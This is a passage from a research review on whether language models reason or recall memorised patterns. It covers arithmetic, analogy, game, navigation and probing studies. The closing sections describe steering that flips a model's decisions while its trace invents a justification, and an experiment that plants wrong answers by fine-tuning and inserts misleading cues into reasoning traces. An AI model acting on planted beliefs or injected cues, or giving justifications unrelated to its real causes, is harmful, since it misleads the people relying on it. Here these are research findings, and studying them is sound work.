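O'Brien and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers into *reversion errors*, which are the answers ordinary arithmetic would give, and *novel errors*, which are wrong under both the ordinary and the altered rule. With more examples, Qwen2.5-72B usually made fewer reversion errors and more novel ones, which suggests that it had begun to apply the new rule, but with mistakes. When digits were exchanged or reversed, it still often gave the ordinary answer after 512 examples.

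The researchers then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on all nine rules. Its accuracy rose by up to 60.6 points on the training problems but by much less on most new ones. On new problems, it still gained 55.1 points when the rule made results negative, but lost 21.4 points when the rule exchanged digits. When the researchers left one rule out of training and tested the model on it, accuracy rose by 31.3 points for negative results, barely changed for remainders (+0.4), and fell by 25.5 points for exchanged digits.

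O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised superficial patterns and had not learned to infer rules in general. Part of the loss of accuracy on exchanged digits might come from a more specific habit, learned from the other rules, of always changing the ordinary answer. Exchanging 1 and 7 turns 15 + 4 into 75 + 4 = 79, and exchanging them again turns 79 back into 19, the ordinary answer. A model with this habit would get such problems wrong, even if it had previously got them right by using ordinary arithmetic. Counting reversion and novel errors before and after training would test this explanation.

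### The dispute over altered alphabets

When told that abcd becomes abce and asked what ijkl should become, most people answer ijkm, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, challenged an earlier claim that GPT-3 could solve such analogies by general reasoning. They tested GPT-3 on altered alphabets, which were less likely to appear in its training data. If e and m swap places, for instance, the letter after d is m, so abcd should become abcm.

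In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested people and three GPT models on more of these alphabets, including some made of symbols. On the simplest analogies, people averaged 75.4% across all the alphabets and did about as well on the altered ones as on the usual one. GPT-4 averaged 45.2% and did worse as the alphabets became less familiar, though it made no errors when asked directly for the next letter or symbol. People also struggled with harder analogies, where the contrast was weaker.

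Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) defended their original claim about GPT-3 in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that altered alphabets require counting each letter's position, which language models do badly. When GPT-4 could write and run code, it usually converted the letters to positions, and its accuracy was close to people's. It did equally well with a new alphabet the researchers had made up, so it had not simply memorised published problems. Of its 50 errors, 23 followed a different but valid rule, a similar share to people's errors.

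Lewis and Mitchell reply that the problems don't require counting, because a solver only has to find the sequence's last letter in the list and take the letter after it. In their view, the code turns an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one about numbers, such as changing 5678 to 5679. They point out that code helped less on tasks where this conversion was less useful, such as repairing or sorting a sequence.

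The experiment with code doesn't settle whether counting was the obstacle, because with code GPT-4 could also reason at length, which might have helped by itself. Without code, it was instructed to give only the answer. A third condition that allowed written reasoning but no code would separate these effects.

One group of errors suggests that the choice of strategy also mattered. When the example skipped a letter, GPT-4 with code got nine of ten sequence-extension problems wrong. In those nine, it assumed the gap was one letter instead of using code to measure it. In the tenth, it used code and answered correctly. Webb and colleagues treat this as evidence that the model has difficulty counting, but it could have used code to count in the other nine problems too.

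Lewis and Mitchell also found a failure that has little to do with letter positions, using grids of digits in which the solver fills a blank by following the pattern. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7% when the blank could be anywhere instead of always in the last cell, although it could identify the blank's position in a simple check. People's accuracy did not fall. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy (79.2%), so not every unfamiliar feature caused trouble. A blank in the last cell may be easier for a language model because the answer is then the next item in the text.

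Numbering each letter in the prompt would test the counting explanation directly. If GPT-4 still failed with every position labeled, something other than counting must have caused the failure.

### Which part of the reasoning depends on familiarity?

When accuracy changes with the frequency of a rule, and difficulty doesn't explain the change, the model depends on familiarity. This *frequency gradient* does not show which part of its reasoning is affected. Let k(r) be the probability that the model understands rule r and keeps it in mind. Leaving aside lucky guesses, this adds one factor to the accuracy formula:

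P(correct | x, r) = k(r) × Σₛ P(s | x, r) × P(correct | s, x, r)

A rare rule could lower any of the three factors. The model might revert to the common rule, choose a less suitable strategy, or choose a suitable strategy but make more mistakes carrying it out.

Base 9 addition could help measure these factors separately because a solver has two good strategies: add column by column in base 9, or convert both numbers to base 10, add them and convert the result back. Researchers could first check whether the model can apply the rule in a single simple case, both before and after it solves the problem. They could then prescribe each strategy to measure execution, and finally let the model choose a strategy and label its traces. The table shows what should happen as the base becomes less familiar if only one factor is affected.

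| Measurement | Only the rule is lost | Only selection gets worse | Only execution gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the simple check | Falls | Same | Same |
| Accuracy with a suitable strategy prescribed | Falls | Same | Falls |
| Share of free attempts using a suitable strategy | Same | Falls | Same |

The simple check must come both before and after the problem, because a model can understand a rule at first and lose track of it later. Reversion errors are also useful, but they aren't enough to identify the cause. Someone who adds column by column but carries at ten out of habit gets 41 for 14 + 27, the same wrong answer as someone who never understood the rule.

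Traces from newer models suggest that even a correctly applied rule may not determine the final choice. In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on a variant of chess in which a capture also blows up the neighbouring pieces. They chose 200 positions where the best move in ordinary chess is a severe blunder in atomic chess. From the same positions, the models' moves reduced their chance of winning 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under atomic rules as under ordinary ones. More reasoning reduced this gap but did not eliminate it.

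Performance collapsed when the prompt left out the atomic rules, so the models did use them. In some traces, however, a model played a move after correctly working out why it would fail under those rules.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because every position contained a trap for someone playing by ordinary rules. The comparison would be fairer if it also included positions chosen because the best atomic move is a severe blunder in ordinary chess. If the models avoided those moves but still blundered in the original positions, familiarity with ordinary chess would be a much stronger explanation.

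## Accuracy inside and outside the training distribution

Researchers who test an already trained model on base 9 or atomic chess have to guess how often either appeared in its training data. The most common test of generalisation removes some of that guesswork. Researchers train a model on one set of problems, then compare its accuracy on an in-distribution test set and an out-of-distribution one. They usually conclude that the model generalised if its accuracy holds up on the out-of-distribution set, and that it memorised if its accuracy collapses.

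Comparing a model's accuracy on problems inside and outside its training distribution requires only an answer key. Interpreting a sharp drop in accuracy also requires knowing how the two sets of problems differ and whether the familiar strategy still works on the second set.

### A card game and a walk through New York

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known comparison of this kind in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning.) They trained an open 11-billion-parameter vision-language model on two tasks, each with a text version and an image version.

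In the card game, the model gets four playing cards and must combine their values into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the rule test, where the prompt stated the new values. With a 2, a 3, a 4 and a king, for example, 3 × 10 − 4 − 2 works under the training rule and 13 + 3 + 4 × 2 under the new one. In the navigation task, the model follows written directions past landmarks in real street scenes. It learned to answer with compass directions such as "northeast", but the rule test required relative ones such as "slightly left".

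Two more tests kept the same rules but changed the images. Models trained on spades and clubs had to play with hearts and diamonds, and models trained on routes in New York had to navigate in cities around the world.

Every model began with some supervised fine-tuning. One copy of each model then received more supervised fine-tuning, and another received reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation.

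| Shifted test | Starting model | More supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images, red suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation with images, other cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

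Reinforcement learning raised every score and supervised training lowered every one, but the results vary considerably in strength. With new card values, reinforcement learning added only about three points, and the model still failed on most hands. The model could also revise its answer after feedback from a checking program, and in the text game the gain rose from 0.48 points with one try to 5.99 with ten. The city percentages match 3, 2 and 14 successes out of 18 routes, so the loss from supervised training there may be a single route.

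Reinforcement learning did not always help either. When Chu and colleagues applied it to a model that had already received too much supervised training, the model kept using the old card values.

A model with one fixed strategy could pass all of these tests. A solver searches for an equation in the same way whether a king is worth 10 or 13, and the colour of the suit doesn't affect the search. The last two rows change a surface cue but keep the problem type fixed, which is half of a crossed test.

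### Following the old prompt

The 1.3% accuracy for navigation in text is suspiciously low, because even a model that could not track direction should do better by guessing among a handful of moves. More likely, the model gave answers the test did not accept, such as "north" when the only options were relative directions.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this explanation on two text-only models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the card game and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Supervised training on Sokoban used the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". When new prompts renamed the commands as numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols, both models scored zero on all three versions.

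Lin and colleagues then built a *fake environment*, in which the prompt still specified numbers but the scoring program accepted only the old words. Qwen scored 93% and Llama 90%, close to their 98% and 92% on familiar puzzles, so both models could still play the game but were not following the new instructions.

The instructions were identical in every training example, so the models could ignore them and still answer correctly. To change this, Lin and colleagues replaced the four commands with random words in each training example and stated what each word meant. In the card game, they varied the values of the face cards. They also tried training on worked solutions instead of answers alone. The table shows the results for Qwen.

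| Training | Sokoban, numbered commands | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, J, Q and K all worth 5 | Cards, J, Q and K worth 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, fixed prompt | 0% | 19% | 23% | 6% |
| Answers, varied prompts | 89% | 9% | 71% | 7% |
| Worked solutions, fixed prompt | 80% | 28% | 90% | 86% |
| Worked solutions, varied prompts | 98% | 40% | 93% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 69% | 10% | 80% | 80% |

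Varied prompts resolved the original study's failures on Sokoban commands but made almost no difference on its card rule, shown in the last column. These results only partly support Lin and colleagues' conclusion that varied prompts resolve the failures in the original study. Llama did no better on the card rule, at 6%. Values above 10 never appeared in training, so a model that read the rule correctly still had to calculate with unfamiliar numbers, which it apparently couldn't do without writing out its working. The original card result therefore seems to reflect both ignoring the rule and being unable to carry out the solution in one step.

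The explanation also fails for one model in the card game, Qwen, which scored 1% in the fake version and so wasn't just using the old values. Llama scored 68% in that version, close to its 71% under the training rule.

The comparison with reinforcement learning needs care because the supervised models imitated solutions written by a larger Qwen model that had itself been trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. On Sokoban, Llama with reinforcement learning is a weak baseline, since it reached only 43% even on familiar puzzles. On five-card hands, Llama did better with reinforcement learning (37%) than with varied prompts and worked solutions (23%).

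After this reply, the slogan no longer holds as a general claim about the two training methods, at least for text. It is still true that training a model to imitate bare answers to an unchanging prompt can make it ignore the prompt. The reply includes no experiments with images, so it doesn't change the results on suits and cities.

### More training and more solutions

Two studies from 2026 suggest that many reports of failed transfer depended on how much training the model received. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 20,480 long mathematics solutions. Its accuracy on several other subjects first fell, then rose above its starting level. After eight passes through the data, its score on the hard science questions of GPQA-Diamond had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%. With the same number of updates but only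 one pass, it reached 46.8%, which would have looked like almost no transfer.

Training on long solutions to Countdown, a number puzzle, was enough to raise the GPQA score to 53.0%. Ren and colleagues attribute this to procedures such as backtracking and checking, which are useful on both tasks. Weaker models trained on the same kind of data wrote longer answers without comparable gains. These results are good evidence that procedures can transfer between subjects. They are weaker evidence that the model chooses a procedure to fit the problem, because a model that backtracks and checks on every question would also gain.

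Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, examined how the amount of training data affects the comparison between reinforcement learning and supervised training. Such comparisons usually give the supervised model one solution per problem, while reinforcement learning generates several attempts at each. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and tested it on twelve benchmarks in other areas. Reinforcement learning, with eight attempts per problem, raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training on single solutions did worse, but it caught up when it used the same number of attempts, about 138,000, most of them with wrong answers. It overtook reinforcement learning when the researchers replaced a tenth of these with attempts from a larger model.

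A language model identified 138 solution methods in the data, and larger datasets included more of the rare ones. That fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning depends on the model having several strategies available. However, as in Lin and colleagues' experiment, most of the solutions came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

Answer format can easily distort these averages. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and guessing earns about 10%, the untrained model scored 9.2%. Reinforcement learning raised this to 45.7%, while supervised training on single solutions from the larger model lowered it to 1.1%. Bad reasoning alone cannot put a score that far below guessing, so most of the supervised model's answers were probably in a form that the scoring program could not read. MMLU-Pro alone accounts for about 3 of the 10 points that reinforcement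 learning added to the average.

In their survey, Yu and colleagues likewise suggest that poor generalisation after supervised training may come from unfavourable training conditions rather than from an inherent limit of the method.

### Problems that need an unfamiliar strategy

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether models choose a strategy to fit the problem, because some of its test problems require a different method from the one practised in training. Its programs generate competition-style mathematics problems from 40 templates. *Exploratory* tests use harder problems of a trained kind, and *compositional* tests combine two skills practised separately. *Transformative* tests resemble the training problems, but the familiar method either fails or takes far too long.

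In one transformative test, the model is first trained to find the roots of polynomials such as −36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240. The usual method is to list every fraction that could be a root and try each one. The test problem is to find the root of x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4, which has no fractions as roots. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns the equation into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which is quadratic in t⁵ and gives x = ⁵√8 − ⁵√4.

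Another test problem is to count the n-letter words that can be formed from three different letters, with n − 1 copies of each. In training, the model learned to go through the cases one at a time. Here it is much quicker to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that repeat a single letter n times.

Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems per setting. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at the trained difficulty and to 83% on harder puzzles. Accuracy at counting shapes in rotated polygons rose from 13% to 69%, but accuracy on problems that combined two practised skills typically rose by less than 6 points.

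Sun and colleagues found that accuracy on the transformative problems was often zero after training. Accuracy improved noticeably in only one of the seven settings, by 10 points, and the traces from that setting showed that the model still used the old method on variants simple enough to allow it.

These zeros could mean that the model lacks the strategy it needs, so they don't prove that it repeats trained patterns. Someone can see that no fraction will work and still not think of substituting t − 2/t. Similarly, reinforcement learning did not teach Krishnamurthy and colleagues' forward-only model to work backwards.

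The result for matrix rank, the number of independent rows in a table of numbers, is harder to explain away. The original model already solved 70% of the transformative problems, so it must have had some method that worked. Training on ordinary matrix problems raised accuracy on those by 56 points and lowered accuracy on the transformative ones by 30. Luchins's subjects lost the short solution to the jar problems in much the same way. Confirming that the practised method had displaced a better one would require labelling the strategies in the traces before and after training. Adding a hint about the new method to the prompt would also help. If the hint restored accuracy, the model could still execute the method but had stopped choosing it.

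Sun and colleagues studied traces from DeepSeek-R1 on ordinary matrix-rank problems of increasing size. In its wrong answers, the share of text spent on calculation fell from about 65% at the easiest level to below 40% at the hardest, and guesses about the answer took up more space. The remaining calculations were more accurate, so errors in longer calculations alone don't explain the model's failures. The shift towards guessing resembles what Pang and Wang found in their string problems. The analysis covers only wrong answers, so it can't show whether successful traces changed as well.

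In about 38% of its wrong responses at the easiest level, DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer but abandoned it after further reasoning, so wrong answers did not always come from a poor method.

### The letter puzzles behind the "mirage"

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, used no ordinary language. (A chain of thought is another name for a trace.) They trained models from scratch to apply two transformations to strings of letters. The first, f₁, moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The second, f₂, moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. In the main experiment, the model applies two transformations in a row and writes the intermediate string before its answer.

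The model's full solutions were exactly right 100% of the time on combinations of transformations it had seen in training, 0.01% of the time on a new combination of known transformations, and never when the test included a transformation it had not seen. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to produce four-letter strings.

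Scoring the trace and the answer separately shows that answer accuracy can understate or overstate how well a model generalises. After training on every pair except f₂ followed by f₂, one model wrote correct intermediate steps for the missing pair but then almost always gave a wrong answer. Another model was trained on f₁ and f₂ in one order and tested on the reverse. Its answers were all correct, which would suggest perfect generalisation, but its traces were all wrong. The order doesn't affect the result, so the model could apply the functions in the order it was trained on and still reach the correct string.

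Zhao and colleagues conclude that apparent reasoning can be a mirage produced by patterns from training. Their experiments show this in the models they tested, but there are several reasons not to extend it to language models in general.

The zero scores on unseen transformations are the least informative results, because the problem names a transformation without defining it. A model that has never seen f₂ cannot know what it does, and neither could a person. The new combination is a fairer test, and the model did fail it. But a little extra training on unseen transformations, about 0.015% of the data, quickly restored accuracy. Zhao and colleagues take this as further evidence that the model depends on similar examples. It also suggests that the model had learned reusable parts, because so few examples could not have taught it the answers to all the other strings one by one.

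The format tests support a similar conclusion. Inserting, deleting or replacing symbols hurt performance more in the letter string or the names of the transformations than in the rest of the prompt. Changing the string or the transformation changes the problem, so a model should respond to it. A model that relied mainly on surface wording should have been more sensitive to changes to the rest of the prompt.

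The theory adds less support than it appears to. Zhao and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

where R_test and R_train are the average losses on test and training problems, B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Δ measures how far the two distributions differ, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have no problems in common. A new combination of transformations shares no problems with the training set, so Δ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2B. No model can lose more than B. In exactly the cases of interest, then, the formula allows everything from perfect success to total failure.

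Zhao and colleagues found similar trends in models of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters that they trained from scratch and in two ready-made models of 8 and 14 billion parameters that they fine-tuned. This is a fairly good answer to the common objection that the models were small. The narrowness of the training is a more serious problem, because fine-tuning a large model on the same few transformations reproduces it. Wurgaft and colleagues' networks memorised when trained on few urns and generalised when trained on many, and a model trained on only two transformations resembles the networks trained on few urns. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, varying one part of the prompt raised Sokoban accuracy from zero to 89%.

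The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* describes an earlier version of the paper, which called language models "sophisticated simulators of reasoning-like text". The current version is more cautious and lists its artificial setting as a limitation. The earlier version also included an exchange in which a Gemini model correctly derived that 1776 was a leap year, then answered that it was a normal year. GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered correctly when the reporter tried the question, though one question is very little evidence either way.

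### Mathematics in training, other subjects in the test

A common version of the test for vision-language models is to train a model on mathematics and measure its accuracy in other subjects. Skywork AI's *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) makes this comparison with a 38-billion-parameter model. The starting model scored 71.3% on MathVista, which is mainly mathematical, and 68.1% on MMMU, a collection of image questions from many academic subjects. One copy was then trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning, and another was trained to imitate mathematics solutions written by the finished Skywork-R1V3.

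Both copies improved on MathVista, to 77.2% with reinforcement learning and 75.9% with supervised training. On MMMU, the copy trained with reinforcement learning rose to 74.5%, while the supervised copy fell to 65.4%. Skywork AI notes that both copies wrote in a reasoning style, and concludes that supervised training had taught the style without the ability to reason.

The comparison shows that a model's output can still look like reasoning while its accuracy in other subjects falls. It is much weaker evidence about strategy, partly because MMMU is out-of-distribution only in a limited sense. The last stage of training used only mathematics, but both copies had already trained on about 12,000 worked solutions in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, so the tests include subjects covered in the previous stage.

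MMMU also depends heavily on knowledge. The finished model scored 68.9% without any written reasoning, more than the supervised copy scored with it. Skywork AI later trained the part of the model that connects images to text on examples from 20 subjects, and accuracy rose from 74.5% to 76.0%. It attributes this gain to correcting knowledge that had become skewed towards mathematics. The supervised copy may have lost knowledge in the same way, as Skywork AI suggests. If so, the copy's lower score needn't mean that it chose worse strategies.

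MMMU was also not entirely independent of the training process. During reinforcement learning, Skywork AI chose between versions using the model's uncertainty at words such as "Wait", a measure the company had checked against MMMU accuracy. This could have favoured the reinforcement learning copy. That copy also learned from 32 attempts per problem, and Hou and colleagues' results suggest that the number of attempts can matter as much as the training method. MMMU's validation set has 900 questions, so the supervised copy's drop in accuracy equals about 24 questions. Chance could explain some of that drop, but it could hardly explain the gap of about 80 questions between the two copies.

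A better test of transfer would use questions that need the same reasoning as the mathematics problems but little new knowledge, and would label the strategies in both sets of traces.

### When the model misreads the image

A model can also get an image question wrong because it misreads the image. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, used GPT-5 to classify the errors made by Vision-R1, a vision-language model trained to reason. Perception errors, such as misreading a chart, made up 55.23% of the total, logic errors 33.05%, and knowledge errors the rest.

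Some of the perception errors appeared only as the trace grew longer. Tian and colleagues interrupted the model at commas, full stops and line breaks and asked for an immediate answer. For 32.35% of the perception errors, at least one of these early answers was right. This overstates how many errors developed late, because the model had many chances at each question and some early answers will have been lucky guesses. But accuracy on two benchmarks with demanding images also peaked partway through the trace and then fell by more than 2 points. The model paid less attention to the image as it wrote. Showing the image again at intervals raised average accuracy by around 1.5 points, which supports their view that the model was losing information from the image.

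Errors like these can make a sound choice of strategy look like a poor one. A model that overlooks the small square marking a right angle, for example, may try a longer method that suits the triangle it thinks it saw. In symbols, if the model's choice depends on the image i only through its reading z, then for a question q

P(s | i, q) = Σ_z P(z | i) × P(s | z, q)

The first factor is perception and the second is selection. A new image style can change the first and leave the second untouched.

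Chu and colleagues found that their models recognised cards better after reinforcement learning and worse after supervised training. Card recognition must therefore account for some of the difference on red suits. They suspect that supervised training fitted the many words that make up the reasoning at the expense of the few that name the cards. Even on familiar suits, supervised training never matched reinforcement learning, despite ten further runs with different settings.

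Researchers can separate the two factors by giving the model each question twice, once with the image and once with an accurate description in its place, and labeling its strategy each time. The description fixes z, so if the model switches to a suitable strategy when it has the description, the problem was perception. If it still picks an unsuitable strategy, the problem is selection or a missing strategy. If it picks a suitable strategy but gets the answer wrong, the problem is execution.

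The two versions of the navigation task come close to this test. Under the new directions, the starting model got 80.8% of steps right in text and 35.7% with images, so it probably struggled with images largely because it misread the street scenes. After more supervised training, its scores fell to 1.3% in text and 2.5% with images. Poor perception can't explain that failure, because the model failed even when the text described the scene perfectly. The comparison isn't exact, because the text and image versions may have had different starting models, and the scores measure accuracy rather than strategy.

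The descriptions must not reveal the strategy. For example, "a right-angled triangle with short sides of 3 and 4" already identifies the problem type. A description that lists the three corners, the lengths beside the lines and the small square in one corner leaves the model to work out what kind of triangle it is.

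## Evidence from inside the model

In behavioural tests, researchers infer a model's choice of strategy from its answers and traces. The model's internal activity can show how early the strategy is fixed and what information affects the choice. As a network processes text, each layer computes a *hidden state* for every token, a long list of numbers that later layers build on. In open models, researchers can record these numbers, or change them and see how the output changes.

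### Reading the strategy before the trace begins

Pang and Wang used hidden states to compare Mono, which often fell back on guessing when string problems got harder, with Mixed, which mostly kept working backwards. They collected both models' traces on the shifted tests, each labelled as derivation or enumeration. For each trace, they recorded the hidden state at layer 21 of 28 at the start of the reasoning and after 100, 200, 300, 500, 1,000 and 1,500 tokens.

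They then trained a probe to predict the strategy label from the hidden state and tested it on traces it had not seen. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the probe's accuracy on derivation traces and its accuracy on enumeration traces. A probe that always predicts "derivation" scores 50%.

A probe can score above 50% just by detecting which problem the model is solving. If the model nearly always guesses on one function, for example, detecting that function is enough to predict the strategy. To account for this, Pang and Wang shuffled the strategy labels among traces that shared both a function and a test set, then retrained the probe. This shuffle preserves how often each strategy occurs with each function on each test, but breaks the link between an individual trace and its label. Probes trained on these shuffled labels still scored 76% at the start of the trace. The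 score was 65% when labels were shuffled within each test set regardless of function, and 50% when all the labels were shuffled together.

Against the strictest of these baselines, the probe could identify Mono's strategy at token 0 (p < 0.001), but could identify Mixed's only after the part of the trace that usually contains the analysis of the function. After that, it identified both models' strategies about equally well, as one would expect once a model has started to carry out its strategy.

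### A habit or a quick reading of the prompt?

Pang and Wang suggest that Mono may start harder problems with a preselected strategy. The timing fits this but doesn't prove it, because by token 0 the model has already processed the whole prompt, including the function's code, and may have estimated that the function would be hard to reverse. Similarly, *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models set the internal directions that control the length of their reasoning when they process the question, before they generate any of the answer.

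A model can settle on a strategy late and still be following a habit. If the opening words of a trace commit the model to a way of reasoning, as in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the strategy may become readable only after those words appear.

The shuffled baseline is a sensible control, but it makes the result harder to interpret. If a model always derived on some functions and always guessed on others, its choice would depend entirely on the function. Shuffling labels within each function would then change nothing, so the probe could never beat the baseline. Mono's early signal must therefore come from differences between problems that share a function and a test set, such as the length of the output. If Mono tends to guess when the output is long, the probe may be detecting the length, in which case Mono would be responding to the problem, though badly.

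For the same reason, Mixed's strategy was partly predictable at token 0. The 76% baseline comes from Mixed, so the function and test set alone were often enough to predict its choice. Mixed also guessed in fewer than a tenth of its Length Change traces, so the probe had few examples of enumeration there, which made a weak early signal harder to detect.

Reading a signal doesn't show that it affects the choice. Researchers have to change the signal to test that. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) did this for a simpler decision, whether to call a tool. Its probes predicted before the first reasoning token whether the model would call a tool. The area under the ROC curve was over 0.9 for two models on two benchmarks, which means a probe had more than a 90% chance of ranking a random case where the model called a tool above a random case where it didn't.

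They then took the average hidden state before tool calls and subtracted the average before other responses. They added this difference to the model's activity or subtracted it, a method called *steering*. At the strongest setting, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering. A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

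After steering changed the decision, the trace often contained a justification for the new one. Asked to play a song when its only tool set the volume, one model correctly said that it could not. After steering, its reasoning ended in a decision to set the volume to 100. The early signal therefore influences the decision, and the trace can give reasons for a choice that something else caused. But steering doesn't reveal what normally produces the signal. Some of the benchmark questions come with no tools, and a model that detects this while reading the prompt has a good reason to decide early.

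### A direction between reasoning and recall

Models can answer some questions by recalling a fact, while others have to be worked out. In Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the difference between the two corresponds to one direction in the hidden states of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored questions from MMLU-Pro between 0 (needs memory) and 1 (needs reasoning), and the researchers split them at 0.5. They then calculated

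r = mean of h(x) over reasoning questions − mean of h(x) over memory questions

where h(x) is the hidden state at the last token of question x, taken from a single layer. Questions further along r tended to have higher scores from GPT-4o (rank correlation 0.84 for LLaMA3-8B and 0.75 for Mistral-7B). Programming problems, which need both memory and reasoning, fell near the middle.

To change the model's behaviour, they replaced h with h + αr, using a positive α on reasoning questions and a negative one on memory questions. The table shows accuracy before and after this change.

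| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro, memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 24.2% → 33.5% | 49.0% → 53.1% | 41.1% → 48.3% |
| Gemma2-9B | 29.2% → 44.7% | 61.9% → 63.5% | 37.5% → 50.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.8% → 21.7% | 35.1% → 36.2% | 37.8% → 43.6% |
| OLMo2-7B | 11.3% → 16.5% | 11.5% → 12.3% | 19.4% → 25.0% |

GSM-Symbolic generates new versions of GSM8K problems by changing the numbers and other details. Suppressing the direction lowered accuracy more on the new versions than on the originals, and slight suppression even raised accuracy on the originals a little. Both sets need the same methods, so a difference in problem type can't explain this result. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models had seen GSM8K in training and partly recalled its answers.

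The accuracy gains are harder to interpret. The researchers chose the sign of α from the question's label, so the model did not have to recognise the kind of question. The main results also lack a comparison with random directions of the same size. In a further test on 184 questions that LLaMA3-8B had answered wrongly, steering raised accuracy from 0 to 21%. Accuracy could only rise in this test, and any disturbance that changed the model's answers would have corrected some of the errors.

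It is also unclear what the direction represents. The direction separated reasoning questions from others across several subjects, formats and languages, which rules out many surface cues. But reasoning questions usually contain quantities to calculate with, and the direction could partly track those.

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows that a clean separation can be misleading. The researchers took 250 deductive, 250 inductive and 250 abductive questions (abduction means finding the best explanation for some observations), using one benchmark for each kind of reasoning. A probe on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model identified the kind of reasoning 100% of the time. When the researchers removed everything in the hidden states that they could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response,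 accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance.

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probe had detected only the format. But each kind of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so removing all information about the benchmark also removed all information about the kind of reasoning. Accuracy had to fall to chance whether or not the model represented deduction itself, so the result leaves open what the model represents. Their steering test is better evidence. Steering towards a kind of reasoning was not significantly better than steering in a random direction, since about five of 20 random directions worked at least as well (p = 0.286).

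*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies models' choices in games, uses another control: it also trains probes on the network's input layer, where a choice should not yet be readable. But at that layer, the state at the answer position holds only the token written there, so the control can miss cues earlier in the prompt. A classifier trained on the prompt's words, length and format would be a stronger baseline.

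*Reason to Rote* finds that memorisation builds on the mechanisms used for reasoning, so the idea of a single switch between reasoning and recall may be too simple, even with perfect controls.

### Misleading cues against planted memories

In *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (ICLR 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) set reasoning against memory as sources of a model's answer. They used multiple-choice questions that each model had originally answered correctly. They interfered with reasoning by adding a misleading cue to the model's own reasoning trace, such as a sentence saying that a reliable expert suggests B. They interfered with memory by fine-tuning the model to associate the question with a particular wrong answer. They then counted how often the model gave the answer suggested by the cue or the one planted in its memory.

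Each method changed some answers in every setting. Combining the two worked better than using either alone when both pointed to the same wrong answer. When they pointed to different wrong answers, the model sometimes gave one and sometimes the other. In some traces the planted answer started ahead but its lead shrank with each step of reasoning, while in others it stayed ahead to the end.

Models were harder to mislead in both ways on mathematics and logic than on other subjects, and larger models were harder to mislead than smaller ones. Distilled models followed both the cues and the planted memories more often than models the researchers classed as trained by reinforcement learning, and were more likely to write a trace that argued for the planted answer.

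These models come from different families, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training method from other differences. A cleaner comparison starts from a single distilled model, R1-Llama-8B, and trains copies of it on mathematics and logic questions. In the table, the cue and the planted memory point to different wrong answers.

| Further training | Follows the cue | Gives the planted answer | Accuracy in training subjects | Accuracy in other subjects |
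|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 38.1% | 72.5% | 71.6% |
| Imitating bare answers | 39.2% | 31.1% | 78.7% | 73.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.9% | 26.2% | 86.9% | 74.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, with memorised answers suppressed | 19.7% | 23.4% | 89.1% | 75.7% |

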